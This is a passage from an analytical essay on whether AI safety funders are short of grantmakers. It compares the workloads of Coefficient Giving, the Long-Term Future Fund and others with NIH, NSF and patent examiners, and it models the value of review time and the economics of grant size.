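Many of the people in the staff column don't investigate grants. Coefficient has 217 employees, of whom 119 work on grants, and 43 of those are on AI teams. The bulletin's count of 75 also includes a share of the staff in operations, communications and partnerships. Dividing the $1 billion by 43 instead of 75 gives $23 million per person. Longview lists ten people in its AI program, which would make its figure $20 million per person.

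For other funders, the staff column leaves out the people who choose the grants. Twelve part-time recommenders worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen part-time evaluators. For the OpenAI Foundation, the bulletin counts only the three people the foundation has publicly named on its AI resilience team. The $250 million figure for the foundation is a guess based on more than $130 million in grants it was finalizing in June.

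The grant counts also have problems. Coefficient's public database for 2026 lists 88 AI-related grants worth $287 million, which is less than a third of what Coefficient expects to give and leaves out the $160 million for Resolution. Because the 2026 data are incomplete, grants per person have to be calculated from 2025 grants and 2026 staff. Manifund's count for 2025 has dropped from 234 to 144, which the bulletin now describes as distinct projects. Some money also appears twice, for example when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot then makes grants.

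### How many grantmakers there are

Julian Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. His estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included program leaders, advisers and people in related jobs. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it.

If 30 to 60 people direct $1.85 billion, each is responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million. These averages are probably too high, because Hazell's count of grantmakers now looks low. Coefficient's AI teams and Longview's AI program alone have 53 people, though some manage or support others instead of investigating grants.

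Money seems to have grown faster than staff. Someone in the discussion of Hazell's post compared archived lists of Coefficient's team and found that its program staff grew about 2 to 2.5 times between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Coefficient's AI safety commitments doubled in 2025 alone.

Marcus Abramovitch based his ratio of 28 safety workers per grantmaker on Hazell's estimate, though he suspected there were a few more grantmakers than he assumed. He estimated the number of workers by extending a growth trend from Stephen McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025. He got his assumption of ten people per organization by asking Claude, an AI model.

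A Coefficient grantmaker wanted to count everyone who could work in the field if funded. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and wrote that many people would say this includes nearly all humans. He also thought the plain ratio of grantmakers to workers had to mean something, because in a field with one grantmaker for every worker, some grantmakers should clearly switch to direct work.

Other commenters on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* disagreed about whether 28 workers per grantmaker was high or low. One noted that many grants pay individual researchers for short periods, which takes more grantmaking time per worker than funding organizations does. Another thought the figure was low compared with fields such as space technology, where specialists must assess 75-page applications, or government subsidy programs that fund fewer than 5 percent of applicants and have painful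 audits. The same commenter asked how much effective altruist organizations used part-time outside reviewers, the usual remedy for such a bottleneck.

The ratio is far higher at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most sciences outside medicine. NSF estimated that it directly supported 357,600 people in fiscal 2024, when it had about 2,000 employees, or roughly 180 people per employee. Many of those people don't work full-time on NSF money, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with Abramovitch's 28. NSF couldn't reach this ratio without outside reviewers, so asking about them is more useful than comparing ratios.

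### Program officers at NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research in the United States, has the best staffing data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, collected ten years of figures. Its *Monitoring of External Research Can Be Improved* (2025) reports 64,946 NIH awards for outside research in fiscal 2023, worth $35.7 billion. NIH had 497 grants management staff, who handle budgets and finances, and roughly 1,686 program officers, who are hard to count exactly because their job titles vary.

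NIH program officers each handle about 39 awards and $21 million on average. Luke Muehlhauser forecast that a new hire at Coefficient would move more than $30 million in the first year, which is higher but of the same order of magnitude. Coefficient's AI grant teams handle $23 million per member, close to NIH's figure. Dollars per person are therefore weak evidence that AI safety funders are unusually short of staff.

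NIH's figure covers one year's funding for every award under way, while Coefficient appears to count a multi-year grant in full on approval. The two methods give similar totals for a funder of steady size, but Coefficient is growing quickly, so its method gives a larger total than NIH's would.

Most of the 39 awards were also made in earlier years. NIH's most common research grant lasts four or five years, so an officer with 39 awards would take on only about eight to ten new ones a year. Coefficient's 232 public grants in 2025 work out to about five for each of its 43 AI grant staff in 2026, or nearly eight each using the July bulletin's count of roughly 30 people. So the gap between NIH and Coefficient in new grants per person is much smaller than the gap between 39 and five, and it may be close to zero.

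NIH officers can handle this load partly because they don't have to judge each proposal's science from scratch. Panels of outside experts score the proposals, and until recently each institute funded them almost strictly in order of score, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial attached to a former NIH official's testimony, *Statement of Dr. Elizabeth Ginexi, Ph.D* (2026).

Officers do much of their work after the award. Every year, they check whether each project has made satisfactory progress and has a plan for delays, and whether its researchers have changed their goals or cut back their effort. Grants management staff look for unusual spending and overlap with other grants.

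Some officers also shape what researchers propose. Ginexi co-wrote 18 funding programs that led to more than 1,000 awards worth $778 million. This is close to active grantmaking, since a good call for proposals can create projects that nobody had planned. She also managed a portfolio of more than $132 million during her 22 years at NIH. If that is her career total, it averages about $6 million a year, well below the agency average.

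Workloads vary widely within NIH. Counting program officers and grants management staff together, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences had 66 awards per person in 2023, while the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences had eight. The institutes fund different kinds of projects, so this gap doesn't measure their relative efficiency.

GAO found some signs of strain, but they didn't closely match changes in staffing. At the National Cancer Institute, awards rose 19 percent over the decade while oversight staff grew only 1.5 percent, and officials there described workload as a challenge. Yet the institutes for aging and for neurological disorders, which had expanded their oversight staff much more, accounted for nearly half of NIH's overdue final progress reports. The aging institute's staff grew 90 percent while its awards grew 129 percent, but the neurological institute's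 staff grew 69 percent while its awards grew only 26 percent.

### The reviewers whom NSF doesn't employ

NSF evaluated 40,000 proposals in fiscal 2024 and funded 11,000 of them, with a budget of about $9 billion. That is 20 proposals per employee, but only some of its roughly 2,000 employees are program officers. If, for illustration, a third of them were, each officer would handle 60 proposals and make 16 or 17 awards a year, using about $14 million of the budget.

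Outside experts do most of the reading for NSF. They reviewed close to 98 percent of proposals in fiscal year 2021, according to the agency's *Merit Review Process Fiscal Year 2021 Digest* (2023). Panels considered most of these proposals, with an average of 3.8 reviewers each, or 4.8 where NSF added individual reviewers to a panel.

In 2024, these experts and others wrote 187,829 reviews. If each took five hours, again only an illustration, the reviews would total about 940,000 hours, or the work of more than 600 full-time people at 1,500 hours a year each. Panel meetings take more time. In fiscal 2016, NSF filled about 16,000 places on 1,882 panels, and attending one in person could mean two or three days away from work.

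A ratio based on NSF's payroll leaves out the work of its outside reviewers. Coefficient's grantmakers do much of that work themselves. A fair comparison would either count NSF's outside reviewers as staff or exclude the hours Coefficient's grantmakers spend assessing a project's merits.

NSF officers decide how much review a proposal needs, pick the reviewers, check for conflicts of interest and combine the comments into a recommendation, which a division director then reviews. They also consider questions that a panel may not, such as whether another funder might pay, whether a risky idea could transform a field, and how a project fits with their other awards. Their job is closer to a foundation grantmaker's than it would be under NIH's traditional reliance on scores, although NSF officers start with several expert opinions.

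AI safety funders could adopt only part of this division of work. Outside experts can assess a research plan that an applicant has written, but they can do less to help a funder find someone to start a new organization. Muehlhauser expected that search to take up most of his new staff time.

### Dollars per person and grants per person

A grantmaker can have a light load by one measure and a heavy one by the other.

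| Funder | People counted | Dollars per person | New grants per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 43 AI grant staff | $23 million | About 5 |
| NIH, 2023 | 1,686 program officers | $21 million | Perhaps 8 to 10 |
| NSF, 2024 | About 2,000 employees of all kinds | $4.5 million | 5.5 |
| BlueDot Impact | 1 FTE | $11 million | More than 1,200 |
| Manifund | 2 FTE | $4 million | 72 |

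BlueDot looks much like Longview or Macroscopic in dollars per person, but it had made about 1,250 grants in 2026 by the start of November. Most were "rapid grants", which average about $3,000 and take about 15 minutes to apply for. The bulletin's estimate of one FTE would allow about an hour per grant. That estimate is probably too low, since BlueDot had 18 to 20 staff by then, but the grants are clearly quick to make.

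At the other extreme, the OpenAI Foundation had announced seven commitments across all its programs by late September, worth $815 million in total, or $116 million on average. A large foundation that makes gifts of that size can give away huge sums with few staff. MacKenzie Scott has also given away billions of dollars with a small team, by making large gifts with few conditions and asking little of recipients afterwards. An NIH officer could also handle more awards by no longer reading annual progress reports.

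Dollars per person therefore depend heavily on grant size, and grants per person on how much checking and follow-up each grant gets. If a grantmaker switches from making ten $1 million grants a year to making five $4 million grants, her dollars double and her number of grants halves, but you can't tell from either change whether she has time to read the proposals in her queue.

Coefficient makes about five grants per person, which is consistent with more than one explanation for its shortage of grantmakers. Critics who think it investigates too thoroughly would expect a low number, and so would Muehlhauser, because his team spends time searching for founders. Telling these explanations apart would require Coefficient to publish how many hours its staff spend reading proposals, including rejected ones, headhunting, and helping existing grantees.

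A sudden increase in workload is probably a better sign of strain than a high workload. NIH's awards per program officer rose from 36 in 2014 to 39 in 2023, slowly enough for the agency to hire and adjust. Funders that double or triple their giving in a year don't have time to do that.

### What happened when NIH and NSF lost staff

The US government cut the staff of both NIH and NSF sharply in 2025. Ginexi, a strong critic of the administration's changes at NIH, cited a *Science* analysis which found that 1,112 workers with doctorates had left NIH by January 2026. That figure doesn't show how many were program officers.

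NIH then awarded fewer than half as many competitive grants in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year as in the same period a year earlier, according to a *Washington Post* analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In some branches, the remaining staff could barely keep up with renewals, much less award new grants, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed by the Association of American Universities (AAU).

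One would expect this when grantmakers are short of time. Stopping renewals would disrupt work already under way, so they make new projects wait. This suggests that an understaffed AI safety funder may keep its total giving high while neglecting newcomers.

But the cuts were not the only cause. Most NIH grants now also need approval from senior employees and the White House, according to program officers quoted in KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power To Fund or Block*. Staff also search applications for words that might attract scrutiny, such as "diversity" and "climate change". AAU relayed a report that a screening tool was flagging up to half of grants, which staff scientists then had to defend or rework. NIH had fewer staff hours and was spending more of them on each grant. Its priorities had also changed, according to the Congressional Research Service's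 *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026), so even a full staff might have made fewer awards.

NSF now has about 1,300 employees, and its biology directorate lost 40 percent of its program officers, according to *NSF Cuts Grant Solicitations in Half and Overhauls Peer Review*, an article by the grant-services company Granted AI that draws on reporting in *Science*. If 40,000 proposals still arrived each year, the number per employee would rise from 20 to 31. To simplify its process in response to these losses, NSF halved its number of funding calls and, as Monmouth University told its researchers, lowered the minimum number of reviewers to two in late 2025.

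Granted AI expects program officers to decide more of the outcomes as a result. That saves them from recruiting reviewers and combining their comments, but it also leaves more of the judgement to an NSF staff that has just shrunk. Coefficient made a similar trade when it required fewer sign-offs on its grants, but it was hiring at the time.

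## Whether less time per grant makes decisions worse

Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and NSF let programs use fewer reviewers, so each could handle more proposals per employee. Such changes help only if the decisions don't get much worse. There is very little evidence on this for AI safety grants. No funder seems to have compared grants it decided quickly with grants it investigated at length, and few have checked systematically how their grants turned out. The best study of rushed reviewers is about patents.

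### What funders know about their own results

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up 23 grants from two of the fund's early rounds. All the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
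| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere found that 11 of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, or 11 of the 17 he could judge. He put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent, which disappointed him at first, but he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. He relied on brief searches of public information and left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. When he followed up on some of the grantees he couldn't find online, a few turned out to have done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

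He also noticed that grantees seemed to have been much more successful when they had already done the kind of work they proposed. A grantmaker can check for this experience in minutes, so some of the most useful information may come early in a review. But a fund that relied heavily on this would mostly support people who could afford to work unpaid first.

Nobody recorded how long the fund's managers spent on each of these grants, so Sempere's results can't show whether more time would have helped. Other published follow-ups have the same gap, and the authors or grantees often choose what to report. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), Scott Alexander printed his grantees' reports in their own words. Many grantees had not replied, some because his request went to spam, and those whose projects failed had less reason to answer.

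Manifund's own review has this problem too. Richardson praised three grants that had turned out well in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. One helped pay for an updated overview of AI safety research, which came out on time but got about half as many upvotes as the previous edition. Richardson would have made the grant even knowing this, but Neel Nanda, one of the two people who made it, was less convinced that it was particularly good. If two informed people can disagree about a small, finished project, it will be hard to agree on how a policy campaign turned out. According to *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, donors often monitor most closely the work they are least uncertain about, such as bed nets, and don't monitor policy and advocacy at all.

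Ajeya Cotra has made grants both quickly and slowly. She told 80,000 Hours that after FTX collapsed, she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, having never made one before, and couldn't look into any of them in much depth. She then spent much longer on a narrow call for proposals to test what AI agents can do, which led to $25 million in grants. She felt that the extra investigation changed the details of her decisions in ways that could matter a great deal, partly because she could work with researchers to improve their ideas. She also acknowledged that a skeptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with far less effort.

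Cotra gave no figures on how either group of grants turned out. Even with those figures, the time she spent wouldn't be the only difference between the groups, because the emergency grants went to people who had lost promised money, while the later ones all went to one kind of research.

### A fund that grew faster than its staff

The Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 from 878 in the year to March 2023. Most of its part-time managers worked between three and ten hours a week. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written as she stepped down as chair, Bergal (2023) said that a single manager by then evaluated most applications, with her as a second reviewer. She wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine."

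Applicants got worse service. The median wait was 29 days, but the mean was 54 because a few applications took a very long time. Bergal took much of the blame for this, but she had no particular reason to think that grant quality had declined.

Her opinion carries some weight because she saw the grants before and after the growth. But the fund had stopped requiring its managers to write detailed public reports because they were overwhelmed with applications. It had also stopped requiring every grant to be public. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked to be left out of the public reports for January 2022 to April 2023. The rush therefore made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the fund's decisions had suffered.

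The fund's approval rate rose from 16 percent to 30 percent. Tired reviewers might approve more projects, but money was also unusually plentiful for much of that period, which would have raised the rate too.

A former manager who commented on Bergal's post thought the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise. In the commenter's experience, managers had very little time and little training or support, but a fair amount of power. Caleb Parikh later argued nearly the opposite, that depth of judgement was scarcer than evaluator hours. Neither cited grant results as evidence.

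Coefficient's technical team reported in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that quality had held up as the team grew. But its staff had grown about as fast as its grants, so this is little evidence about whether shorter reviews make decisions worse.

### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examiners in the United States get a set number of hours for each application, 19 on average. The number depends on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts it by roughly 10 to 15 percent, according to *Responses to Questions for the Record*, Wasserman's written answers to a Senate committee. Examiners in the highest pay grade therefore get about half as much time as those in the lowest.

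Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. This is better than comparing senior examiners with junior ones, who may be different kinds of people. After a promotion, examiners tended to scrutinize applications less and grant more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality.

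IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that the data covered 1.4 million applications, and that examiners at grade 14 had a 29 percent higher grant rate than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. That estimate is less certain than the comparison between grades, because doubling the time would give junior examiners far more than any examiner in the data had.

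Examiners also gain experience as they are promoted, which might change how they decide. Frakes and Wasserman cautioned that the two effects are very hard to separate, especially at the lower grades, where examiners tend to spend only a short time. Still, if experience had only made examiners better at recognizing good inventions, the additional patents should not have been unusually weak, so lack of time is a more natural explanation.

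Applying this to grants requires some care, because the law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements. An examiner has to find a reason to refuse it, usually by searching for earlier inventions, so one who runs out of time is likely to grant it. A grantmaker, by contrast, has to find a reason to approve a proposal and then persuade a colleague. If she runs out of time, the proposal usually waits or is refused.

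So the patent study is good evidence that reviewers with less time check less. That leads patent examiners to approve bad applications, but for most new grants it probably leads grantmakers to reject good ones.

Some grants are more like patents, in that rejection needs more justification than approval. Ending support for an established group takes an argument, so a grantmaker in a hurry may renew the grant. A hurried grantmaker may also approve a project because a trusted person recommended it. A funder anxious to spend a growing budget may start to treat approval as the normal outcome, and shorter reviews would then let more weak projects through.

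### Funding bad projects and missing good ones

Funders sometimes find out that they supported a bad project, but they rarely hear what became of the good ones they refused. Bergal and colleagues report that in 2022 and early 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4 percent of all applications, or 50 percent if desk rejections (refusals after a first look) are excluded. The fund therefore rejected about a quarter of all applications at the first look, and it has published no check on whether any of them were good.

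Grantmakers remember avoiding time-consuming projects. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, Parikh wrote that many of the unusual grants he was most excited about had taken a disproportionate amount of time. Over the years, he adjusted what he would consider to what was practical for the fund's parent charity. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement*, the head of another grantmaking team regretted not having argued harder for some promising but hard-to-evaluate opportunities.

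If this is typical, a rushed funder will favor ordinary projects by people it knows. That works against a funder hoping for rare large successes, since ordinary projects are less likely to produce them. Favaloro's experience is some evidence on the other side. When he looked for projects his team had missed, he found few excellent ones that were ready to start.

An invented example shows how much each kind of mistake can matter. Suppose there are 100 proposals, and the money each one costs would produce 1 unit of value if spent elsewhere. Five would produce 30 units each, two would do 30 units of damage each, and the other 93 would achieve nothing.

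| What the funder does | Grants | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Funds everything unread | 100 | −10 |
| Rejects only the two harmful projects | 98 | 52 |
| Also rejects 40 useless projects | 58 | 92 |
| Rejects those 42 and one big success | 57 | 63 |
| Rejects those 42 and two big successes | 56 | 34 |

Rejecting the two harmful projects is worth 62 units. Rejecting 40 useless ones is worth another 40, but losing two of the successes in the process would more than cancel that gain. A funder in this position could safely be less strict about projects that may achieve nothing, as long as it still checked for harm.

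A funder with less money should be stricter. If the money for each grant would produce 2 units elsewhere, rejecting only the harmful projects gives a result of −46, while the strict review gives −22. The strict review does better because the money it saves by avoiding wasted grants is worth more than the two successes it loses.

The concern about harmful grants is the hardest part to apply to AI safety. A short conversation may reveal that a researcher plans to publish a technique that helps attackers. But more checking might not have helped with Coefficient's grant to OpenAI, because people still disagreed years later about what grants to AI companies had done. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* asked forum readers for their views on this. Extra hours help only with harms that someone could have foreseen, and even then it may be more useful to ask someone with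 different expertise than to have the same grantmaker spend another day on the proposal.

### How much reviewers can see in advance

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited its grantmakers to include predictions in their grant write-ups, such as a 70 percent chance that a grantee would reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022) analyzed these predictions in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that were due, they had scored 743 as true or false.

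Prieto used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers scored 0.217, only a little better than always saying 50 percent.

The grantmakers were well calibrated: things they called 70 percent likely happened roughly 70 percent of the time. They were much weaker on resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. When about half of all predictions come true, resolution can range from 0 to 0.25. Theirs was 0.037, so they could not say much about which grants would do what they hoped. A Brier score is roughly 0.25 minus resolution, plus calibration error, so their score implies a calibration error of only about 0.004.

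Longer investigations may still be useful. Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, at the end of investigations done mainly for other purposes. In Luke Muehlhauser's explanation, people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of what they know, while better resolution requires gathering information and using it carefully. If so, sharper forecasts would take significantly more time, and Prieto wasn't sure they would be worth it.

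The predictions also came from all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including COVID-19 vaccines and cage-free eggs, and grantmakers usually scored their own predictions. The predictions covered only projects that had already passed a review. Telling a good grant from a very good one is probably harder than telling either from a hopeless proposal, so the grantmakers may have been better at deciding what to fund than these scores imply.

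The outcome can also depend on who does the review. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, describe growing concern that a patent applicant's chances depend partly on which examiner gets the application. The Long-Term Future Fund ran a similar risk when it moved to one main evaluator for most applications. If reviewers disagree a lot, adding a second reviewer may improve decisions more than giving the first one more time.

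The value of extra review time per grant depends on what the funder gives up to provide it. Suppose two reviewers' scores for the same proposals correlate at 0.3, only because both reflect real quality. One reviewer's score then correlates with quality at about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3), and the average of three reviewers' scores correlates with it at 0.75. A fund with 90 proposals and enough staff time for 90 reviews could read every proposal once, or pick 30 at random and have three people read each.

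If the funder has money for 18 grants, reading every proposal once is better. The chosen projects would be about 0.8 standard deviations above the average proposal, compared with 0.5 if it read only 30. If it has money for just three grants, reviewing 30 carefully is slightly better, at about 1.3 compared with 1.2. A funder with plenty of money should therefore spend less time on each proposal rather than leave some unread. It can do better than either approach by reading everything quickly and then asking for more opinions on the close cases.

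These figures are based on the assumption that quality follows a bell curve. If a few projects were instead far more successful than the rest, leaving 60 proposals unread would be riskier, but reviewers might also find the best projects harder to recognize.

### When another hour is worth spending

An hour of review is useful for the decision only if it could change the decision. Say a grantmaker has an estimate of how far a proposal is above or below the funding bar, and she expects another hour to move that estimate up or down by a typical amount s. If the possible changes follow a bell curve, the expected gain from the hour is

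s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

where z is the distance from the bar divided by s, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the share of the curve below z.

For an hour that typically moves the estimate by $50,000 worth of value, the formula gives:

| Current estimate | Expected gain from one more hour |
|---|---|
| At the bar | About $20,000 |
| $50,000 above or below it | About $4,200 |
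| $100,000 above or below it | About $420 |

In the earlier example of a funder with ten grantmakers and $100 million, an hour of grantmaker time was worth about $5,900. That funder should spend another hour on the proposal at the bar and decide on the other two without further review.

This is the best argument for Coefficient's decision to cut steps mainly for grants that are clearly good enough. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement* describes a team that had reached a similar conclusion. The team had come to think that most of what it wanted to fund would clear the bar anyway, so it started spending less time on evaluation and more on creating new opportunities.

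The rule works only if grantmakers accurately judge how uncertain their early impressions are, because an overconfident grantmaker will stop reading too soon. In Prieto's data, events that grantmakers thought at least 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time. Staff had scored only eight such predictions, so the result justifies only some caution about proposals that look obvious.

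The formula also treats the proposal as fixed, but Jake Mendel's conversations with Jason Gross were valuable because they changed the plan. A funder that shortens its investigations should be careful about cutting such conversations, even with applicants it has already decided to support.

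## Whether the cost of evaluation pushes money toward large grants

Some of the work behind a grant, such as doing the legal checks and writing the memo, takes about as long for a $20,000 grant as for a $2 million one. If an investigation takes 40 hours and each hour costs the funder $150 in pay and overheads, the total is $6,000, which is 30 percent of the smaller grant and 0.3 percent of the larger one.

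When a funder is short of staff, a grantmaker's pay understates the cost of their time. A grantmaker who moves $30 million in 1,500 hours, roughly what Luke Muehlhauser expected of new hires in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, moves $20,000 an hour. At that rate, 40 hours would otherwise move $800,000. The funder can still spend that money later, but if grants made now would do 30 percent more good than grants made later, the delay is as bad as losing $240,000, or twelve times the smaller grant.

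### The smallest grant worth making

Say a project costs d dollars and does r times as much good per dollar as the funder's next-best use of the money. The project's gain over that next-best use is worth (r − 1)d dollars. If the investigation takes h hours and each hour is worth w dollars, the grant is worth making only if

d > wh/(r − 1)

At the invented funder with ten grantmakers and $100 million, an hour was worth about $5,900. The smallest worthwhile grants would then be roughly:

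| Hours of work | 1.5 times as good as the next-best use | Twice as good | Three times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| 10 | $118,000 | $59,000 | $30,000 |
| 40 | $472,000 | $236,000 | $118,000 |

If an hour were worth only its $150 cost, a 40-hour investigation would require no larger a grant than the one-hour row does.

A funder short of time may prefer a fairly good large grant to an excellent small one. If a $2 million grant does 1.2 times as much good per dollar as the alternative, the extra good equals that of another $400,000 spent on the alternative. For a $20,000 grant that does three times as much good per dollar, the equivalent figure is $40,000. If each grant takes 40 hours to evaluate, the large one adds ten times as much good per hour of evaluation.

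In practice, grantmakers spend less time on small grants. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* argues that most grantmakers don't spend long on any one grant, and shouldn't. Evaluating a large grant can take much longer than 40 hours and still cost little per dollar granted. Resolution, the new alignment research organization, wrote that its $160 million grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. If one person at Coefficient worked on nothing else for those six weeks, the 240 hours cost about $36,000, or 0.02 percent of the grant.

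Rejected applications add to the cost of small grants. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. If each application took two hours to review (an illustrative figure), the fund would have spent about 200 hours, or $30,000 of staff time. That is nearly a quarter of what it gave away.

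Even a fund that wants to make tiny grants may have a minimum grant size. The manager of one small-grant fund recalled that the organization handling its payments preferred not to make grants below about $2,000 because of the overhead, though the manager wasn't sure of the exact figure.

### How large the grants are

According to a forum commenter, the median AI safety grant in 2022 was $239,000 at Open Philanthropy and $19,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. The commenter counted 53 grants totaling more than $70 million at Open Philanthropy and 135 totaling about $5 million at the fund.

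More recent averages, mostly calculated from the November bulletin, show a similar gap.

| Funder | Period | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, public database | 2025 | 232 | $1.8 million |
| Coefficient Giving, public database | 2026 so far | 88 | $3.3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | 88 | $390,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | 2026 | 115 | $550,000 |
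| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | 27 | $370,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 to 2026 | More than 820 | About $42,000 |
| Manifund | 2025 | 144 | $42,000 |

The database omits Coefficient's grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Including them raises Coefficient's average grant for 2026 to at least $5.8 million, although many smaller grants may be missing too. Its individual grants range from $12,000 to $160 million.

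Of the $160 million for Resolution, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well the organization hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Making part of the money conditional lets Coefficient make a very large commitment before it knows how fast the group can grow, but someone will have to check the conditions later.

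### Does the cost of evaluation explain the large grants?

If Coefficient mainly wanted to save staff time, it could make longer grants without giving more per year. Its support for Epoch AI seems to have grown in both ways. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, which is a third of the new $68 million grant and so presumably the first of three yearly payments. If the earlier grant covered the 18 months in between, it came to about $5.7 million a year, so Epoch's annual support has quadrupled while the length of the grant has doubled. The longer term explains some of the increase in the grant's total, but the higher annual amount explains more.

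Redwood's history is stronger evidence of growth. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.42 million in four grants when it was new, so large early grants are not new. In August 2022 it gave Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months, and later another $5.3 million. The current grant of more than $70 million over two years provides about five times as much per year as the August 2022 grant but lasts only a third longer. A constant wish to save evaluation time would not explain why the amount fell and then rose.

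Coefficient Giving cites other reasons for making bigger grants, including the chance that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. Resolution would be expensive even if evaluating it cost nothing, because it wants to narrow the gap in resources between independent alignment research and AI companies, and it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's average grant also rose, by about 40 percent. The fund has its own evaluators, so Coefficient's staffing can't fully explain why grants grew at both funders. More money and more ambitious applicants probably contributed at both. But the fund's evaluators are also short of time, so the comparison doesn't rule out the time needed for evaluation as another cause.

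Muehlhauser's priorities are better evidence against a simple preference for grants that take little time to evaluate, because his team moved toward creating new grantees, which takes the most staff time per dollar. A funder trying only to maximize dollars granted per hour of staff time would have done the opposite, unless it expected some of those new groups to become large grantees and raise that ratio in the long run.

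A grantmaker's familiarity with an applicant may matter as much as the size of the grant. The commenter who calculated the 2022 medians suggested that an established organization might find it easier to get $1 million than an individual would to get $10,000, because the administrative work is similar and the organization is easier to trust. Someone replied that the real divide was between people grantmakers knew and people they didn't. Epoch lists a $70,000 grant from Coefficient in March 2025 to improve a mathematics test for AI models. Coefficient already knew Epoch, so it could probably approve such a small grant with little new investigation.

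Still, Coefficient could hardly have spent its 2026 budget through small grants. The money for Resolution, Redwood and Epoch would pay for about 7,000 grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's average size. If each took ten hours to evaluate, they would occupy 47 full-time grantmakers for a year, more than the 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams. There probably aren't 7,000 such projects worth funding anyway.

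The cost of evaluation therefore probably explains why large funders make few grants of $20,000 better than why Coefficient made one of $160 million. EA Funds says institutional funders work at a scale where evaluating smaller grants is rarely practical. Project Tailwind's grants start at $200,000, and in September Coefficient moved its career grant program for individuals to BlueDot Impact.

To measure this effect properly, a funder would have to compare the expected good per dollar of small proposals it rejected with that of large ones it funded. If the rejected proposals scored higher, the cost of evaluation would be a likely reason. No funder has published such a comparison.

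### Legal work on small grants

Newcomers are often individuals or young companies, and a US private foundation must do extra legal work to fund either. The US Internal Revenue Service explains in *IRC Section 4945(h)* that, with narrow exceptions, a foundation owes an excise tax on a grant to an organization that isn't a public charity unless the foundation exercises expenditure responsibility.

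The cost of evaluating a grant is only partly fixed. The accounting firm Wiss writes in *Private Foundation Grants* that the depth of the inquiry before a grant should be proportionate to the amount and the recipient's history. But the foundation must document even a brief inquiry, and a small grant still needs an agreement and reports. A new company also has little history to check.

Grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes come under a separate rule. The foundation must get advance IRS approval for its procedures, choose recipients on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis, and supervise the grants. The IRS approves a foundation's whole system, so approval costs much less per recipient for a foundation that funds 300 people than for one that funds three.

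The foundation then keeps records on each person, whatever the size of the grant. *Advance approval of private foundation grants*, another IRS guide, lists what the records include: the information used to assess the person, any relationship between the person and the foundation, the purpose and amount of the grant, and follow-up such as annual reports.

Public charities don't face the same rules, but unusual grants can burden them too. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh gave individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy and nonpartisan advocacy as examples of legally complex recipients. He thought it was reasonable for his fund's parent charity to be cautious, but he didn't want to make the same tradeoff himself. The charity is working on ways to simplify such grants for the Transformative AI Fund.

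### What newcomers lose

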